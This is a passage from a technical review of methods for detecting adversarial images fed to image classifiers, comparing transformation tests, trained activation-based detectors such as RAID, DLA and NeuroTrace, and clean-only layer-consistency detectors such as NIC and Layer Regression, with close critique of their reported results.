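score(x) = Σ p_c(x) × ln(p_c(x) / p_c(t(x)))

The score is about 0.01 if the probabilities of cat and dog go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15, and about 1.15 if they go to 0.20 and 0.80. Against untargeted CW attacks, the AUC was 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.966 on ImageNet. Zooming in by 5% worked almost as well, and combining several transformations improved the results only a little more.

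A flip can still help with detection when the classifier was trained on flipped images, even though such a classifier might be expected to treat both versions alike. Bahat and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without flips and found no meaningful difference in detection. They point out that training on flipped images teaches a network to give both versions the correct label, but doesn't force it to give them the same output when that output is wrong.

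Noise does equally well in a test on medical images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) study classifiers that label chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina as healthy or diseased. They add weak random noise to the image eight times and take the median change in the classifier's single output. They flag the image as attacked if this change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes in clean images. Across three networks, three datasets and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool), the average TPR was 94.8% at an FPR of 3.0%.

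Smoothing removes part of the perturbation, but noise leaves all of it in place, so it is less obvious why noise should work. In a neuron that just adds up its inputs, the attack would still shift the output, and the noise would add only a small random shift. However, noise can undo an attack if the image lies close to a class boundary or in a small region where the label is wrong.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska made this more likely, because their iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. An attacker who kept going would leave the image further from the boundary, where the same noise might not be enough. The two researchers also chose the noise level after comparing results at five levels. The best level overall was 0.03, but the best for DeepFool, which makes the smallest changes, was 0.01.

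A third test comes from *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It slides a small mask across the image, runs the classifier at each position, and averages the entropy of the outputs. The entropy is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class and, with ten classes, 3.32 when it assigns them equal probability. The test uses only outputs and doesn't compare the masked copies with the unmasked image. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was over 62% in most cases and reached 96.5% in the best one. The lower figure is weak, since guessing would give 50% on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

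The score also misses some of the instability it should detect. Suppose the network assigns 99.9% probability to "cat" under half the masks and 99.9% to "dog" under the other half. The label depends on the mask, but the entropy at each position is only about 0.01, well below the default threshold of 0.1. Comparing each output with the output for the unmasked image would reveal the change.

*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) also uses a hidden layer. Its detector, Argos, redraws parts of the image to fit the classifier's label. A generative model draws these parts one pixel at a time, given the preceding pixels and the label. For an image with 32 rows, one copy has rows 9 to 16 redrawn, another rows 17 to 24, and a third rows 25 to 32, while a fourth combines all the redrawn rows. If the label is right, the new rows should fit the picture. When an attack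 made the classifier mistake a "go straight" road sign for "go straight or turn right", a redrawn copy looked like a mixture of the two signs.

Argos measures the straight-line distance between the image and the combined copy in the last hidden layer, as well as the KL divergence between the outputs. It also scores how probable the image is according to a generative model and how typical its representation is of its label, neither of which requires a copy. Argos had an average TPR of 80.7% at an FPR of 5%, and an average AUC of 0.934, across three datasets and a range of attacks, one of them adaptive.

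The hidden-layer comparison may not account for most of this success against ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, the hidden-layer distance alone had an AUC of 0.54 against DeepFool, 0.67 against CW and 0.77 against a weak PGD attack. The probability of the image, used without a copy, reached 0.99 against CW and 0.98 against PGD. Redrawing probably changes the representations of clean images so much that the distances for adversarial images don't stand out. Redrawing is also slow. Kiani and colleagues needed about 107 seconds for 100 small images on one graphics processor.

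### Why some attacks escape and some clean images don't

An attack can survive a transformation by pushing the image far enough into the wrong class. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 5 logits on the clean image, and smoothing removes 80% of an attack's effect. If the attack lowers the lead by 6, "dog" leads by 1 before smoothing, but "cat" leads by 3.8 after it. If the attack lowers the lead by 40, "dog" leads by 35 before smoothing and by 3 after it. The network then gives "dog" a probability of nearly 100% before smoothing and 95% after it, so the L1 score is only about 0.1.

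This may be why feature squeezing missed so many BIM images, even though the network gave CW images a slightly higher average probability. With only one rival class, a probability of 98% corresponds to a lead of just 3.9 logits, and the probability barely changes once the lead exceeds 10. BIM, like PGD, can push an image far past the boundary, so some BIM images could have much larger leads than the CW images, but the published average probabilities wouldn't show this.

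The flip test can still detect attacks that give the wrong class high confidence. The CW attack has a setting for how far the wrong class must lead. Bahat and colleagues raised it from 0 to 8 on ImageNet, and the flip test's AUC stayed close to 1. They also report that PGD was easy to detect. In Li and colleagues' masking test, by contrast, images attacked with BIM or PGD had entropy close to that of clean images. A flip may disrupt the whole perturbation at once, whereas a small mask leaves most of it intact. The 7 by 7 pixel mask that Li and colleagues use in one demonstration covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

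Clean images near a decision boundary can get high scores. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.2 logits and smoothing lowers the lead by 1, the probability of "cat" falls from 55% to 31% and the L1 score is 0.48. If the lead is 5, the same shift gives a score of only 0.02. A small share of uncertain clean images can therefore raise the threshold for every image.

In feature squeezing, rounding MNIST digits to black and white changed the network's outputs on clean images so little that a threshold of 0.0005 was enough. The same rounding on CIFAR-10 required a threshold of 1.9997, almost the maximum, and detected only 1.3% of the adversarial images.

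The detector can miss an attack that is too strong for the transformation to disrupt. If the threshold is high, it can also miss an attack that barely succeeds, because the outputs change too little. Suppose the wrong class has a probability of 73%, the average for DeepFool images in the CIFAR-10 test, and the correct class has the remaining 27%. If smoothing cuts the wrong class to 20%, the network labels the image correctly again, but the score is only 1.06, below the threshold of 1.14.

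Leaving out uncertain images improves the results. On chest X-rays, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector flagged 98.0% of attacked images and 1.8% of clean ones when they kept only cases where the classifier's output for the original image was within 0.2 of the correct answer. When they included every case, even those the classifier got wrong without an attack, the detector flagged 86.1% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. A hospital could not apply this filter, because it requires the correct diagnosis and the original image.

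Ordinary mistakes cause a similar problem. Bahat and colleagues found that the classifier's output also tends to change when a clean image it gets wrong is flipped, though less than for adversarial images. Argos separated misclassified clean images from correctly classified ones with an AUC of 0.838 on CIFAR-10. An alarm is therefore evidence that the label is unreliable, but not necessarily that someone has tampered with the image. Users may welcome such a warning, but a test that leaves out misclassified clean images will underestimate how often alarms occur without an attack.

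Since each transformation misses different attacks, several can be combined to improve detection. Liu and colleagues tested individual transformations against CW, FGSM and BIM on ImageNet and concluded that none could detect every kind of attack. They then trained a neural network, AdvJudge, to detect adversarial images from the scores of nine transformations, and it did considerably better than any single one. Such a network needs adversarial examples for training, unlike a threshold set on clean images. Liu and colleagues set aside 480 images from each attack for this purpose.

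## Training a classifier on activation differences

A second, binary classifier can be trained to detect attacks using the network's recorded activations from clean and attacked images. Once the classifier is trained, the network processes each incoming image once, and the classifier turns the resulting activations into a score. This method doesn't need the several transformed copies of each image that AdvJudge requires.

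The designer has to decide how much of this information to give the classifier. Even a small network can produce thousands of activations per image, and a classifier that receives all of them may learn chance patterns in its training data. Summarising the activations reduces that risk but can discard the traces of the attack.

### Distances from typical clean images

Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, reduce each layer to a single number. They ran 40,000 clean photographs of faces through a face-recognition network and averaged the representations at each layer. These averages serve as the reference in place of the missing original. For a new image, they compute the Canberra distance from the average at each layer:

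distance = Σ |a_z − μ_z| / (|a_z| + |μ_z|)

Here a_z is the activation of neuron z for the new image, μ_z is that neuron's average activation over the clean images, and the sum is over all neurons in the layer. Suppose two neurons have averages of 1.0 and 0.3, and the new image gives 2.0 and 0.1. The distance is 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83. The second neuron contributes more, even though its activation changed only a fifth as much, because the formula divides each change by the size of the activations.

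The VGG-Face network has 20 intermediate layers, so each image becomes a list of 20 distances. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups, then classifies the list. Goswami and colleagues tested this classifier on two face collections not used for training. Its accuracy was at least 99.7% on the first and between 84.4% and 86.8% on the second, depending on how they altered the images. With only the most informative layer, its accuracy still averaged 95.8% on the first and 79.3% on the second.

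Most of these alterations were black bars over parts of the face, thin grid lines, and pixels with flipped bits, which are easy to see and are not attacks in the usual sense. The researchers also tried DeepFool and universal perturbations (a single pattern that fools the network on many different pictures). Their detector beat two older ones by at least 11% in every case except DeepFool on the second collection, where the margin was just over 3%.

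A single average suits frontal photographs of faces because they look broadly alike, although unusually bright or dark ones still caused false alarms. It would probably suit CIFAR-10 less well, since a clean image of a truck could easily be further from the average of all ten classes than an attacked image of a cat.

In *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces* (2018), Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues replaced the single average with one reference per class. They recorded a ResNet-50's activations at 16 points and measured the distance from each to the references for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gives 16 lists of 1,000 numbers. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, then takes the lists as input in order. The method built on an earlier detector that looked for an image's nearest neighbours in only one layer,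 as Carrara, Falchi and colleagues explain in *ERCIM News*.

The order matters because an attacked image can match a clean one in the last layer after differing from it in earlier layers. Suppose a clean image of a dog is at distances 3, 2 and 1 from the dog reference in three successive layers, and 5, 7 and 9 from the cat reference. An image of a cat, altered so that the network classifies it as a dog, might be at distances 5, 4 and 1 from the dog reference and 3, 5 and 9 from the cat reference. The two images have the same distances in the last layer but different ones in the first two.

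Carrara and colleagues tried two kinds of reference for each class, the average representation and the medoid, which is the training image with the smallest total distance to the others in its class. With the LSTM and cosine similarity, medoids gave a mean AUC of 0.968 over five attacks, while averages gave 0.804. One possible reason is that an average can fall in a part of the representation space that contains no real images.

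The best version of the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.996 on FGSM and three iterative attacks, but only 0.854 on L-BFGS, an early attack by Szegedy and colleagues that searches for a small change to the image. For FGSM and the iterative attacks, the limits on the size of the change ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, which is 2.5 to 10 times the limit that Croce and Hein use on CIFAR-10. The classifier had been trained on examples of every attack in the test.

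### How RAID chooses its neurons

RAID, the detector by Eniser and colleagues, doesn't measure distances from a reference. It gives the classifier the raw activations of a few dozen neurons, which it chooses as follows:

1. Run a set of clean images through the network and record the activation of every hidden neuron.
2. Attack the same images and record the activations again.
3. Average each neuron's activations over the clean images, and separately over the attacked ones.
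4. Subtract one average from the other and ignore the sign.
5. Drop the half of the neurons with the smallest differences.
6. Draw 64 of the remaining neurons at random.
7. Train a random forest on the activations of those 64 neurons, with each recording labelled as clean or adversarial.

A random forest combines the predictions of a set of decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether neuron 12 is above 0.4. RAID uses 32 trees.

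Four invented neurons and two pictures are enough to show the selection:

| Neuron | Clean cat | Clean lorry | Attacked cat | Attacked lorry | Clean average | Attacked average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

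RAID keeps neurons A and C and drops B and D. If it monitored only one neuron, it would pick A or C with equal probability. It drops D, which changes the most for both pictures, because D rises for one and falls for the other, so the changes cancel in the average. The layer gap for either picture would include D's change.

The differences only determine which neurons to monitor. When it classifies a new image, the forest receives only that image's activations. Suppose a tree flags any image that gives neuron A an activation above 0.55. It will flag an image with an activation of 0.75 whether an attack raised the activation from 0.3 or the image is clean and produces that value naturally.

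Monitoring more neurons improves detection, since a clean image that is unusual in one neuron may be ordinary in the others. Eniser and colleagues tried 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 neurons. The AUC rose with the number of neurons, but only slightly beyond 64.

They also compared choosing neurons at random with choosing those with the largest differences. With 64 neurons, choosing by largest difference improved the AUC in only one case, by 0.01, and made some results slightly worse. They suggest that the top neurons may all react to the same images, while a lower-ranked neuron may react to others. Random selection also lets them train many different forests as a precaution against adaptive attackers.

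Selecting the neurons with the smallest differences gave an AUC of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is chance. This supports dropping the bottom of the list, but doesn't fully justify dropping half of it. The largest of these tests covered only 256 of the 2,208 neurons, about 12%, so neurons like D could still be useful if they lie higher up in the discarded half.

### What RAID detects

Eniser and colleagues split the 10,000 test images of each dataset into halves, attacked both, trained the forest on one half and tested it on the other. They repeated this eight times with new random neurons. In each row of the table, the training and test attacks are the same:

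| Attacks | MNIST: TPR | FPR | AUC | CIFAR-10: TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM or PGD, each alone | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 95% | 6% | 0.99 | 93% | 13% | 0.96 |
| DeepFool | 88% | 1% | 0.99 | 87% | 20% | 0.91 |
| CW (L2) | 93% | 5% | 0.98 | 93% | 24% | 0.91 |
| DeepFool and CW together | 96% | 9% | 0.98 | 96% | 30% | 0.90 |
| All six together | 99% | 16% | 0.99 | 99% | 34% | 0.96 |

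The perfect scores on FGSM, BIM and PGD are less impressive than they look, because these attacks could change every pixel value by up to 0.3. DeepFool and CW make much smaller changes, and when the forest was trained on either attack, it wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

The bottom row combines a high AUC with false alarms on a third of all clean images because the data contained far more adversarial images than clean ones. The CIFAR-10 test had about 26,600 adversarial images and 3,600 clean ones, and the training data had a similar imbalance. With so many adversarial images, a forest makes fewer training errors if it labels uncertain cases as adversarial. The imbalance also makes the forest's 95% accuracy less impressive, since a detector that flagged every image would have scored 88%.

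The AUC of 0.96 depends on the mix of attacks, though not on the imbalance between clean and attacked images. About half of the adversarial images came from FGSM, BIM and PGD, on which this forest had an AUC of 1.00. On DeepFool and CW alone, its AUC was 0.89. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but would miss more of the attacks that are hard to detect.

Eniser and colleagues compared RAID with mMutant and with two detectors based on "surprise". LSA estimates how probable an image's activations are, given those of the training images. DSA takes the distance to the nearest training image of the class the network chose, and compares it with the distance from that image to the nearest one of any other class. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC of each detector across the attacks:

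| Detector | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| DSA | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| LSA | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| mMutant | 0.27 to 0.99 | 0.12 to 0.97 |

RAID was the most consistent detector, even though the researchers gave its surprise-based rivals an advantage by choosing the best layers for them separately for each attack. RAID had an advantage over mMutant, because it had trained on all six attacks and mMutant doesn't train on attacks. Even so, mMutant did slightly better on CIFAR-10 against DeepFool (by 0.01), JSMA (0.03) and CW (0.04).

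Its AUC against PGD was 0.12. PGD often makes the network give the wrong class a probability of 99%. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the labels of PGD images were usually more stable than those of clean images when the network changed slightly.

Eniser and colleagues also replaced the random forest with other simple classifiers. Random forests did best, ahead of single decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. Doubling the number of trees to 64 raised the AUC by at most 0.01.

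### Passing on whole layers

Other detectors give the binary classifier entire layers and let it select which activations to use. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) records every activation in the network's dense layers, where each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Dense layers usually come near the end of an image classifier. *DLA* joins the activations into one long list and trains a second, six-layer neural network on it, called the alarm model.

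They report results as F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of adversarial images flagged, FP the number of clean images flagged, and FN the number of adversarial images missed. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags every image scores 0.67, and one that flags half the images at random scores about 0.50.

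When the alarm model was trained on the attack it was tested on, its F1 score was at least 0.975 on MNIST but between 0.727 and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The lowest CIFAR-10 scores were for the CW attack and were only slightly better than the score from flagging every image. Sperl and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 alarm models flagged an average of 22% of clean images and missed an average of 16% of adversarial ones.

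They also trained a combined alarm model on all the attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network, it scored between 0.741 and 0.772 on each attack separately and 0.932 on all of them together. If each of the six attacks contributes as many images as the clean set, flagging every image would score 0.92 on the combined set, so the higher score doesn't mean that the detector works better on a mixture. For the other CIFAR-10 network, the combined model scored 0.864, which is below that baseline.

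An earlier design, SafetyNet, uses a support vector machine trained on a discrete code made from the network's ReLU outputs. According to Sperl and colleagues, its designers expected adversarial images to produce different patterns of ReLU activations in the late layers than normal images do. The coarsest possible code would record only whether each neuron is on or off, so activations of 0, 2.3, 0 and 0.4 would become off, on, off, on. A small shift in the activations would change this code only if it turned a neuron on or off.

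Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, keep the most information from the activations. They attach a small convolutional network, the detector, to one layer of the classifier and feed it that layer's feature maps, which hold each filter's activation at every position in the image. The detector can therefore use the location of unusual activations. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the detector trains.

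Their attacks were far weaker than RAID's. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity limits for FGSM and BIM ranged from 1 to 4 steps on the 255-step scale (0.004 to 0.016), so RAID's limit of 0.3 is about 19 times the largest. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector was still more than 80% accurate for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that reduced it below 10%.

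These results show that a trained classifier can detect perturbations too small for people to see. Metzen and colleagues take this as evidence that the perturbations an attack generates follow regular patterns. If they were a random sample of the many perturbations that would fool the network, a classifier would have little to learn.

The detector worked best on FGSM and BIM attacks when attached to a middle layer, where the feature maps still had their full resolution, and on DeepFool attacks when attached to a later one. Wójcik and colleagues similarly found that FGSM was easiest to recognise after the first block and DeepFool in the last two.

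On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, accuracy was at least 85% in all but one setting. The exception was an L2 version of BIM at its lowest limit, where the detector did no better than chance. However, a detector trained on the same attack at three times that limit recognised these weaker images with 78% accuracy, so they were evidently detectable even though training on them had failed.

### Attacks missing from the training data

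A trained detector has to recognise attacks that its developers didn't think of. Eniser and colleagues tested this by training RAID on attacks of one type and testing it on attacks of another. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Trained on | Tested on L-infinity attacks | Tested on L2 attacks | Tested on L0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (FGSM, BIM, PGD) | – | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| L2 (DeepFool, CW) | 0.95 | – | 0.91 |
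| L0 (JSMA) | 0.73 | 0.85 | – |

A forest trained only on L-infinity attacks was almost useless for detecting the other attacks, but training on the others worked well for detecting L-infinity attacks. Training on any one of the three L-infinity attacks gave an AUC of 1.00 on the other two. A forest trained on either DeepFool or CW had an AUC of 0.86 on the other.

Eniser and colleagues conclude that training on stronger attacks helps against weaker ones. The size of the change in activations may explain much of this. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 for clean images, 0.3 for CW images and 0.9 for PGD images. A tree trained on PGD could put its boundary at 0.55, and CW images would fall on the clean side. A tree trained on CW would put its boundary near 0.25 and detect both attacks.

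Metzen and colleagues provide better evidence for this, because they varied the perturbation limit while keeping the attack the same. Detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones, but those trained on large perturbations did not generalise well to small ones.

The kind of perturbation evidently matters as well as its size. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, JSMA made far larger L2 changes than CW, yet RAID had an AUC of 0.85 on the L2 attacks after training on JSMA alone. Its AUC was only 0.73 on the L-infinity attacks, even though their perturbations were large.

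It also isn't always clear which attack to train on. On the ImageNet photographs, Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on FGSM was 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool, while one trained on DeepFool was 84% accurate on FGSM. This fits the rule about stronger attacks, but on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, and detectors trained on BIM did relatively well on DeepFool.

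Sperl and colleagues argue that their method will most likely detect future attacks. Their MNIST results give some support for this, but their CIFAR-10 results don't. Averaged over alarm models trained on different attacks, the F1 score for CW images was 0.50 on both CIFAR-10 networks, which is what random guessing would achieve. They note that, for the ResNet, only the alarm model trained on CW could detect CW.

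### Adding the connections between neurons

A more recent detector gives its classifier the connections between neurons as well as their activations. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) argue in *NeuroTrace* that detectors usually examine layers one at a time and miss how an attack spreads from one to the next. They turn each run of the network into a graph, leaving out nodes with very weak activations. Each node represents a neuron or, in convolutional layers, a filter's feature map, and stores the mean and L2 norm of its activations and the share that are zero or close to it. An edge joins two nodes if one feeds the other, and stores the weight of that connection.

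A graph neural network then classifies the graph. In each of three rounds, it updates every node's numbers using the average of its neighbours' numbers, so that information from one layer reaches the layers around it. After the third round, it averages the numbers over all nodes and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

Ben Hmida and Khan tested this on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and one of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD. When they trained and tested on the same attack, the AUC was at least 0.994, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% was between 89% and 99%. Each test used 200 clean images, so an FPR of 1% means two false alarms.

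They then trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, and vice versa. The AUC stayed above 0.997 in all six tests, but there were probably very few test images. The published rates include 93.33%, 96.67% and 98.33%, which are consistent with 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. With so few clean images, a single false alarm would push the FPR above 1%.

The choice of attacks is the larger problem. Ben Hmida and Khan allowed CIFAR-10 perturbations of up to 0.3, as in RAID's L-infinity tests, where a forest using 64 neurons also had an AUC of 1.00 on unseen attacks. They did not test CW or DeepFool, the attacks RAID detected least well. Their results therefore don't show whether the graph detects anything that a simpler list of activations would miss.

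NeuroTrace detected 98.3% to 99.8% of the attacks, while CIGA, another graph-based detector, detected 90.0% to 99.5%. But the NeuroTrace paper doesn't test how much the edges contribute. The weight on an edge is the same for every image, so two graphs can differ only in the activation statistics and in which nodes are present. The average graph had 2,330 nodes for each of the three attacks measured, which suggests that few nodes ever drop out and that the detector relies mostly on the statistics.

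Extracting the graphs is also slow, whereas RAID takes milliseconds. Ben Hmida and Khan state in one place that extraction takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per image, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds for the ResNet-20, and they recommend the method mainly for offline analysis.

### Attacked or merely noisy?

A classifier trained on clean and attacked images learns whatever separates the two groups. Attacked images are slightly grainy, so the classifier might only learn to detect grain. It would then do well in the laboratory but wrongly flag clean photographs that are grainy because they were taken in poor light.

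Eniser and colleagues checked for this by adding images with random noise to the CW test and counting them as clean. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an L2 change of about 11 on a CIFAR-10 image before values are clipped to the valid range. In Xu and colleagues' test, the change from CW's L2 attack was 0.29. A detector that measured only noise would have scored the noisy images as more likely to be adversarial than the CW images, and its AUC would have fallen to around 0.45 if half the clean images were noisy. RAID's AUC was at least 0.85.

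This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, but the researchers removed images that the network misclassified, and noise this strong probably causes many mistakes. If noisy images made up only a tenth of the remaining clean images, the AUC could be 0.85 even if RAID could not tell noisy images from CW images at all.

Sperl and colleagues gave each noisy image the same amount of distortion as its adversarial counterpart. The F1 score fell from 0.988 to 0.896 for FGSM on MNIST, from 0.977 to 0.913 for CW on MNIST, and from 0.815 to 0.791 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, which they regard as a small loss. If the test had equal numbers of clean, noisy and FGSM images, and the MNIST detector caught 99% of the attacks while flagging 1% of the clean images, a score of 0.896 would mean that it flagged about a fifth of the noisy ones. The detector can mostly tell noise from an attack, but noisy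 images still cause many more false alarms than clean ones do.

They also tested whether the alarm model merely detects that the network has made a mistake. They trained one on the activations of clean images that the network misclassified, labelled as attacks, and it failed to detect such mistakes in new images. This suggests that an attack changes the activations in ways that an ordinary error doesn't, whereas the flip test by Bahat and colleagues flags both. The evidence is limited because the networks made few errors on their training images. The CIFAR-10 ResNet classified practically all of them correctly, so there was almost no data for training an alarm model.

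## Checking one layer against another using clean images only

A detector trained on attacked images can miss attacks unlike those in its training data. One way to avoid this is to train the detector on clean images alone. It learns how the activations in one layer normally relate to those in another, and flags images whose activations don't fit that relation.

Wang and colleagues examined attacked images of cats. In the first layer, the activations still resembled those of cats, but in the last hidden layer, some resembled those of dogs. Either layer's activations could come from a clean image, but clean images rarely produce this combination. A developer can learn the normal combinations by recording both layers' activations for many clean images. The method depends on the attack changing some layers much more than others. If every layer changed from cat to dog together, the detector would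 miss the attack.

### NIC and the layer-wise autoencoders

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) takes the idea from software, where programmers check invariants, which are conditions that hold whenever a program runs correctly. Its value invariants describe the activations that clean images produce in one layer, and its provenance invariants describe those in two consecutive layers. NIC represents each invariant with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean examples and needs no attacked ones. It flags any image that violates an invariant.

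Ma and colleagues illustrate the second kind with two layers of four neurons:

| Image | Activations in layer 1 | Activations in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digit 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Clean digit 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Adversarial image | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

The adversarial image's activations resemble those of a 1 in the first layer and a 0 in the second. The image satisfies both value invariants, but no clean digit produces this pair of patterns. Real layers have too many activations to train on directly, so NIC compresses each layer's list before joining the two lists.

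NIC detected at least 90% of the images from every attack in the test, including FGSM, DeepFool, CW and JSMA. On ImageNet, it detected 100% of FGSM images, compared with 43% for feature squeezing, but feature squeezing did slightly better on the L2 version of CW (92% to 90%). Neither kind of invariant, used alone, worked well on all attacks.

Flagging an image if it fails any one check lets false alarms add up. Twenty checks that each flag 1% of clean images could together flag as many as 20%. NIC also compares only neighbouring layers, so an adversarial image whose activations drift slightly further from normal at each layer might pass every check.

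Wójcik and colleagues trained small autoencoders at several layers. An autoencoder compresses a layer's representation into a short code and then rebuilds the representation from it. Training also pushes the codes of clean images towards a bell-shaped distribution. Each layer then gives two numbers, the reconstruction error and the code's length as a vector. An unusual length means the representation is unlike those of most clean images. As the attacks grew stronger, the error rose more than the length did, and the error was also more useful for detection.

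When the attack is unknown, an isolation forest learns what these numbers look like for clean images and flags outliers, the points that are easy to separate from the rest. But each autoencoder reads only one layer, so every reconstruction error can be small even when the early layers' activations look like those for an ordinary cat image and the last layers' like those for an ordinary dog image.

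### Predicting late features from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, compare layers that are much further apart. Their detector, Layer Regression, works in four steps:

1. Run a clean image through the classifier and record the activations of three early or middle layers.
2. Keep a fixed slice of each layer and join the slices into one list, v.
3. Train a small network, m, to predict the last hidden layer's representation from v. It has two hidden layers of its own and sees only clean images.
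4. For a new image, use the prediction error as the score.

The error is the average squared difference:

score(x) = (1/D) × Σ (mⱼ(v) − aⱼ(x))²

Here aⱼ(x) is activation j in the last hidden layer, mⱼ(v) is the prediction for it, and D is the number of activations in that layer. Suppose the layer has one activation for "cat" and one for "dog". A clean image of a cat gives (1.0, 0.0), the prediction is (0.9, 0.1), and the score is 0.01. After an attack, the early layers have barely changed, so the prediction is (0.8, 0.2), but the actual activations are (0.1, 0.9) and the score is 0.49.

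The argument for expecting such a mismatch resembles the one Jonas and Evans made about the gap between input and output. Mumcu and Yilmaz apply it to the first and last layers and infer that the largest change to any activation is greater in the last layer than in the first:

max |aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)| > max |a₁(x′) − a₁(x)|

The 2024 paper presents this as a theorem. The peer-reviewed version, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025), correctly calls it a conjecture, because the inequality depends on how the layers are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and constants by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the gap at the first layer 1,000 times larger. To test the claim, Mumcu and Yilmaz divided each gap by the combined length of the two representations, which removes the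 dependence on scaling. For PGD attacks on a ResNet-50, they found a larger relative change in the last hidden layer than in the first.

Uneven change still isn't enough to guarantee detection. If G is the gap in the last hidden layer, P is how far the prediction moves and c is the prediction error on the clean image, all measured as straight-line distances, then:

error on the attacked image ≥ G − P − c

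With G = 10, P = 2 and c = 3, the error is at least 5, which is more than the clean image's error. With G = 6 and the same P and c, the error is only certain to be at least 1. The error is certain to rise only if G exceeds P + 2c, so the prediction must be fairly accurate on clean images and change very little under the attack.

Layer Regression's small network must predict late activations from early ones accurately for clean images but poorly for attacked ones, and these two requirements conflict. A network that copied the classifier's own layers exactly would make no errors on clean images, but it would also turn an attack's small early change into the same large late change, so its predictions would match and it would detect nothing. Layer Regression can work only because its small network approximates the layers' behavior on clean images without reproducing their response to an attack,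 so a more accurate predictor would not necessarily make a better detector.

### Which layers to read

The choice of input layers involves a similar trade-off. The first layer changes least under attack, but the last hidden layer is hard to predict from it. A layer near the end makes prediction easy but has already changed with the attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices on DeiT, a transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another), using CIFAR-100. PIF in this table is an attack that changes the image patch by patch:

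| Attention layers read | AUC on PGD | AUC on PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

Detection using the last attention layer was barely better than chance. The network still misclassified the images, but the regression's input and target had changed together.

The 2025 version recommends picking three layers at random from the middle 60% of the network, but the experiments only partly follow this rule. For example, the 13th of ResNet50's 15 candidate layers and the 15th of InceptionV3's 94 both fall outside that range. For DeiT on CIFAR-100, Mumcu and Yilmaz used layers 5, 6 and 7, and their main results repeat the two AUCs shown for those layers in the table above. They evidently chose these layers by comparing scores on the attacks used in the test. The regression needs only clean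 images, but a developer with no attacked images could not have chosen layers this way and might have ended up with an AUC of around 0.75.

### What the 672 combinations measure

The main experiment in the 2024 paper tested eight defences against static attackers, using seven attacks, two datasets (ImageNet and CIFAR-100) and six classifiers. That makes 672 combinations, or 84 for each defence. Three of the attacks are ordinary gradient attacks: BIM, PGD and APGD, which is one of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD. The other four (PIF, ANDA, VMI and VNI) are designed to fool networks that the attacker can't inspect, although here the attacker had full access to the classifier.

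Mumcu and Yilmaz report an "average detection performance" of 97.6% for Layer Regression and 82.9% for the next best method. The figures are average AUCs, 0.976 and 0.829, so they don't mean that the detector caught 97.6% of attacks. Layer Regression's averages for each classifier were:

| Classifier | Layers read on ImageNet | AUC on ImageNet | AUC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 8, 13, 17 of 37 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
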